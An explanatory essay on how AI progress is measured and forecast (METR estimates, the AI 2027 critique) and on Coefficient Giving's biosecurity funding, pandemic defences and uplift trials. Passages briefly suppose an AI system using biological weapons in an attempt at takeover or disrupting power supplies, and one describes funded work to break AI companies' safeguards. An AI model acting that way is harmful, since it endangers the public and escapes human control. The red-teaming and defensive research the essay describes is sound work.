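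The economic case for taking hours at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. Lewis thinks this is sensible but finds only a loose connection between task length and usefulness in practice. While horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain. METR has repeatedly warned that results on its fairly tidy tasks do not carry over directly to other work.

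### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Three months after the essay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, rather than time horizons, and found that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

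Lewis's objection therefore applies to the number, although he has not discussed it. Comparing two rates of growth requires units that stay the same size, though not a true zero, and AECI's units presumably depend on an assumed curve, as the ECI's do. The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

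The claim that progress has sped up is safer than the claim that it has doubled, because all those estimates are above 1. Lewis allows that people can sometimes judge which of two gaps is larger without being able to say by how much. METR also had evidence in other units, from eleven weeks its staff spent at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

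This other evidence makes a real acceleration more likely, but outsiders cannot examine most of it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Restricting the claim to well-specified tasks also leaves Lewis's second step unresolved, because such tasks may be a poor guide to messier work.

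### AI forecasts and the size of the risk

Lewis has been as critical of forecasts as of measurements. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people, and supports it with a quantitative model of when this might happen. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, examined the code and argued that the model had a questionable basic structure and little empirical validation, and that the written account misdescribed parts of it. Another reader asked which better model people should base their decisions on.

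Lewis answered that this understated the critique. He read titotal as arguing that the supporting work was "in fact, not good" and should persuade nobody who did not already agree, not just that the scenario was a little less plausible than its authors believed. He added that the critique implies that anyone who wants to use models to make decisions should use many different ones, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. Lewis was explaining titotal's argument and didn't say that he agreed with all of it. One participant replied that planning for extreme uncertainty still requires at least a vague idea of how likely each outcome is.

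Later evidence is more favorable to the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. This weakens the case for dismissing fast progress because of titotal's criticisms of the code, but it does not answer those criticisms, since a badly built model can still give roughly the right date.

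Lewis was bleakest about AI forecasting in a separate discussion of whether to assume that trends continue, where he called AI "a complete epistemic mess". He argued that almost all exponential growth eventually levels off because the universe is finite. A population of 1,000 people that grew by 0.9% a year would equal the number of atoms in the universe after about 20,000 years. But early on, a curve that will level off soon looks almost identical to one that will level off much later. He guessed that, as a general rule, expecting a trend to level off soon is slightly the better bet. In most fields, knowing what drives a trend gives much better evidence than any such rule, but he was not sure this was true of AI.

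That remark expresses doubt about predictions and does not mean he thinks the danger is small. Lewis recommends replacing broad questions about AI with specific ones. For cybersecurity, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered software flaws, tests of models and reports from people in the field. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* similarly recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing samples of models' work side by side.

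Lewis thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary of progress in AI as a whole, because people already care about money and jobs. But extrapolation can mislead even with good units. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

Lewis's clearest comparison of AI with biological risk is in his 2020 report for 80,000 Hours. He put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion a year and spending on AI safety at tens of millions, a gap of at least thirtyfold. These figures indicate how neglected each problem was, and the report separately treats AI as probably the larger risk. Both judgements would favour working on AI for someone equally suited to either field. They predate the present generation of language models, and no later ranking by Lewis is known.

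Lewis has written that many senior members of the effective altruism movement regard AI as the settled priority for the foreseeable future. He was explaining why fewer people now write on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, and he did not say that he shared this view.

### From a virology score to weapons uplift

Lewis has not applied his two steps to biology, but they fit a common inference there. People use a model's score on a virology test to infer how much it would help someone seeking a weapon. Suppose a new model scores 60% on such a test and its predecessor scored 40%. The new model is probably better at answering virology questions, but it does not necessarily know 50% more virology, since the extra questions it answered correctly might be easy or hard.

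How far a model's ability to answer questions translates into help for a person is even less certain. If a project requires ten independent decisions, all of which must be right, and a person simply follows the advice of a model that is right 40% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 0.01%. At 60% it is still only 0.6%, whereas a rise of the same size from 80% to 100% would take it from 11% to certainty. These figures only illustrate how equal gains on a test could have very unequal effects on what someone can do, since people on real projects can notice mistakes and retry.

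An uplift trial avoids much of this problem because it counts successes, and a count has a true zero. The trial's tasks may still differ from making a weapon, however. Without a trial, a higher virology score is a reason to expect more uplift from the new model, but it doesn't show how much more.

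## Open Philanthropy's funding where AI meets biology

Funders have to decide what to fund before anyone knows how much AI helps people who want biological weapons. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding biosecurity about five years before COVID-19. Its programme aims to guard against catastrophic biological risks, especially those from advanced technology. Coefficient Giving says it has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. That total is probably out of date, since the team expected to give more than $100 million in 2026.

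The programme's positions are those of its leader, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, and his team, not of Lewis, whose only documented link to the funder is the 2020 grant.

### Measuring and limiting AI models

Open Philanthropy funds some research into what AI models can do in biology. In March 2025 it gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts does on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The group's score gives people a reference point they can understand for a model's score. It is also a harder standard than one expert's score, because a model that beats one virologist might still lose to several who pool their knowledge.

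Open Philanthropy files its grant *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* under AI risk. Its older grants list, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens. The biosecurity total therefore leaves out at least some of Open Philanthropy's funding for work on AI and biology.

Other grants aim to limit misuse, for example by detecting dangerous requests to a model or screening orders for synthetic DNA. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie explained that screening is valuable because even someone with frightening instructions from a model still has to obtain physical materials, and suppliers can check who is asking for them.

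### The risk estimate and the case for physical protection

In the same interview, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes. That is roughly 70 to 200 times the 0.014% a century that he and Millett once calculated from past attacks for terrorism alone. The gap shows how much the newer estimate depends on his judgement of where technology is heading.

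The interview's summary calls this the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie later wrote in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* that biological threats are unlikely to kill everyone directly. He thinks most of the existential risk is indirect. A pandemic might leave too few people to rebuild industry, or an AI system might use biological weapons in an attempt to take over.

Wiblin asked Snyder-Beattie why he works on biology when AI may be more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie answered that even if AI carried a 30% risk of extinction, biology would be at most about ten times less important. He added that progress is easier in biology and that fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst cases. The ratio is ten to one if biology's extinction risk is 3%, but thirty to one if it is 1%, in which case the argument depends much more on how few people work on the problem and how much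 they can achieve.

He prefers physical protection partly because vaccines can cost far more than making a virus. The United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the September 2001 attacks, while the horsepox synthesis cost about $100,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. A defender who prepares a separate vaccine for every possible threat will run out of money, and an attacker can always choose a threat the defender has not prepared for.

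In *The Four Pillars* (2025), Snyder-Beattie therefore looks for defences that do not depend on predicting the pathogen. Every pathogen has to enter the body to harm it, and there are only a few ways in. He thinks the first three pillars could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, his team believes the whole plan could cut the risk by at least half.

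### The four pillars

The first pillar is protective equipment, mainly to protect breathing. People can clean water and cover their skin, but they have to keep breathing, and respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in rich countries that have largely controlled waterborne diseases. *The Four Pillars* compares equipment by protection factor, where a factor of 100 means one particle in 100 gets through.

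| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Elastomeric half-face respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask that lasts more than ten years in storage and can be used for six months with the same filters. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear respirators that filter air in both directions, one particle in 100 gets out and one in 100 of those gets in, so exposure falls 10,000-fold. He thinks this might stop transmission between people even in the worst case, because a person can breathe out only so much infectious material.

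His goal for the United States is to stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, to protect the people who run power plants, waterworks and hospitals. That budget allows less than $17 per respirator, which is below the range in the table, although some manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. Estimates of the number of essential workers in the studies he draws on range from 12 million to 45 million, so 30 million respirators may not be enough.

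Snyder-Beattie's second pillar is safe buildings, which he calls biohardening, because people have to take respirators off to eat and sleep. Keeping people apart may be enough against a disease that spreads only from person to person. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, would be harder to defend against. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they might persist in soil and dust. Possible defences include air filters, ultraviolet light and glycol vapours, which kill airborne microbes and are already used in stage fog machines. Snyder-Beattie also suggests, speculatively, that households could improvise filters from insulation and furnace fans. He would count the pillar as a success if randomly chosen people could convert a building within two weeks and cut their exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

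Respirators and safe buildings do not help if nobody knows there is a threat. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear, and an airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world unnoticed. The third pillar, detection, relies mainly on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, rather than looking only for known pathogens. The aim is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month (ten doublings), so the alarm has to come by the time about 0.1% of the world, or some eight million people, is infected.

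The fourth pillar is medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, which would eventually let people return to normal life. Snyder-Beattie thinks even the international goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days is too slow for a fast-spreading pathogen. If infections double every three days, 100 days allows 33 doublings, enough in principle to turn one infection into more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, but by then a vaccine would be too late for most people. He is optimistic about medicine in the long run because he suspects it is easier to find a molecule that disables a pathogen than to design a pathogen with no weaknesses. His team still gives medical countermeasures lower priority than physical protection, because scientists can work on a cure once they know the threat, but respirators must be stockpiled beforehand.

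### If AI helps design the pathogen

Suppose terrorists use a biological design tool to make an airborne virus that resembles no known virus and that existing vaccines do not stop. Snyder-Beattie discusses only some of this case, so how the pillars would work against it must partly be inferred from the plan.

Respirators should still work, because a filter catches particles whatever genes they carry. A virus that could infect someone with only a tiny dose would reduce the safety margin, but human failures are more likely, such as badly fitting masks or not buying a stockpile. Air filters in buildings have the same advantage. Disinfectants are a little less certain, since some microbes are hardier than others.

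Detection is harder to judge. Sequencing could pick up the virus's genetic material, but someone would have to recognise it as dangerous. Snyder-Beattie argues that AI tools able to redesign a pathogen to escape screening should also be able to do the screening, because checking something is generally easier than creating it. This is less clearly true of genetic sequences than of mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line, since a sequence's effects on the body may be impossible to predict without experiments. However, a sequence that keeps doubling in wastewater is suspicious even if nobody knows what it does.

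Medical countermeasures would be the weakest defence. The scenario assumes that existing vaccines fail, and although AI might speed up the design of new ones, companies would still have to test and manufacture them. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue more broadly in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI speeds up attack much more than defence because defences need physical infrastructure. This is a reason to build the stockpiles early and to doubt any plan that relies on reacting quickly.

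The plan is less complete if the attacker is an AI system. Respirators would block its virus but would not stop it from disrupting the power supply or the deliveries that the first two pillars depend on.

### The missing comparison with internet search

Critics have objected more to the research on AI models than to the respirators. In 2023 *Propaganda or Science* attacked the evidence behind proposals to restrict open models, which anyone can download and alter. The essay checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It argued that such proposals need evidence both that models supply information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon.

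Several of the sources traced back to one experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. In a second study, apparently by the same researchers, participants used an open model to try to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary steps but not all. Neither study had a comparison group that looked for the same information with only a search engine.

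The essay also noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first paper's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. It suggested that the funder had either overlooked the missing controls or got the supportive footnotes it wanted. But the grants went to organisations and do not show that the funder had any say in how the experiments worked. Commenters also objected that the policy paper did not propose banning existing open models. The paper asked developers to assess the risks before releasing new ones.

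One co-author of the second paper, speaking personally, conceded much of the criticism. The team had considered and rejected a search-only group, and the co-author agreed that the paper did not show that current open models made bioterrorism by non-experts more likely. The co-author still expected future models to do so, because a model can act as a cheap expert tutor rather than just repeat facts. The co-author suggested that anyone who doubted this should also be willing to bet that models would have almost no effect on drug research. The critic answered that closed models would help attackers too, because most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are innocent in themselves.

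Later studies did include the comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that planned an attack using only the internet with teams that also had language models. RAND, which published the study, reported that models of that generation did not measurably change the risk. SecureBio staff helped Hong and colleagues with the laboratory trial, in which the comparison group had only the internet.

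An organisation at the centre of the criticism has since helped with a properly controlled trial that found no significant benefit on its main measure. This counts against the suspicion that such research always produces the same result. It does not show that Open Philanthropy paid for the improvement. Hong and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as their funders.

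### Where the money is going in 2026

In April 2026 the team invited applications from anyone with a suitable project. The announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, says the team wants to "spend more and spend faster" because AI could help people make new biological weapons and AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* prioritizes respirators and clean air, safeguards on technology, policy work and recruitment. For AI, it seeks tests convincing enough to prompt action if a model fails them, and safeguards that remain effective as AI models get better at coding. One suggested project would test whether models can help experts work on new dangerous pathogens. Others would measure how quickly open models are catching up on weapons-related abilities, or regularly try to break the safeguards of leading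 AI companies. The test on experts would fill a gap left by Hong and colleagues, who studied mostly beginners. It is meant to confirm danger, and a negative result might not be enough to rule it out.

The call puts sequencing-based detection, ultraviolet light and medical countermeasures outside its core priorities, although the four pillars include all of them. Medical research used to have a clearer place in Open Philanthropy's funding. *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* lists $3.55 million for influenza antivirals at KU Leuven and about $1.8 million for drugs against henipaviruses, a family that includes Nipah. But the call shows only part of the funder's plans. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that very few of his team's grants come from reading applications, and the call still includes advocacy for government spending on detection.

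Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, which could give it a financial interest in the policies it supports. In October 2026 it promised to donate any shares it receives from such investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The promise addresses the financial conflict but not the 2023 complaint that the funder's beliefs shaped the research.

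### Comparison with Lewis's 2020 priorities

Lewis has made no known comment on these grants, so any comparison with his views is an inference. In his report for 80,000 Hours, he complained that existing work often overlooked risks of this size and mostly did not address the most likely causes of such disasters. The 2026 call, which emphasizes engineered threats, is close to what one would recommend based on that complaint. Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology. Lewis also thought people were a greater danger than nature, though by a smaller margin and for a wider class of disasters.

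Lewis and Snyder-Beattie differ more on who is dangerous now. Lewis expected most of the risk from a new capability to come first from states and only later from weaker groups. Snyder-Beattie guesses that about 80% of the risk comes from terrorists and other non-state groups, 15% from states and 5% from scientific accidents, leaving aside AI systems that act on their own. He warns against taking these numbers literally. They fit the later part of Lewis's sequence, when the risk comes from weaker groups, and depend on AI giving those groups much more help than the laboratory trial found.

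Snyder-Beattie answers such doubts by arguing that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify a sprint. This argument is strong for respirators, which would also protect people from a state's weapon or a natural influenza pandemic. It is weaker for restrictions on open models, which burden legitimate users and bring little benefit if the models provide little uplift.

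Lewis's work on information hazards also bears on the proposed tests with experts. A trial that showed exactly where a model helps a trained biologist could give an attacker information they lack. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, and an advisory board weighed the risks of publication before authorising it. A trial about new dangerous pathogens would need a stricter review, and its sponsors might have to keep the most useful results secret.
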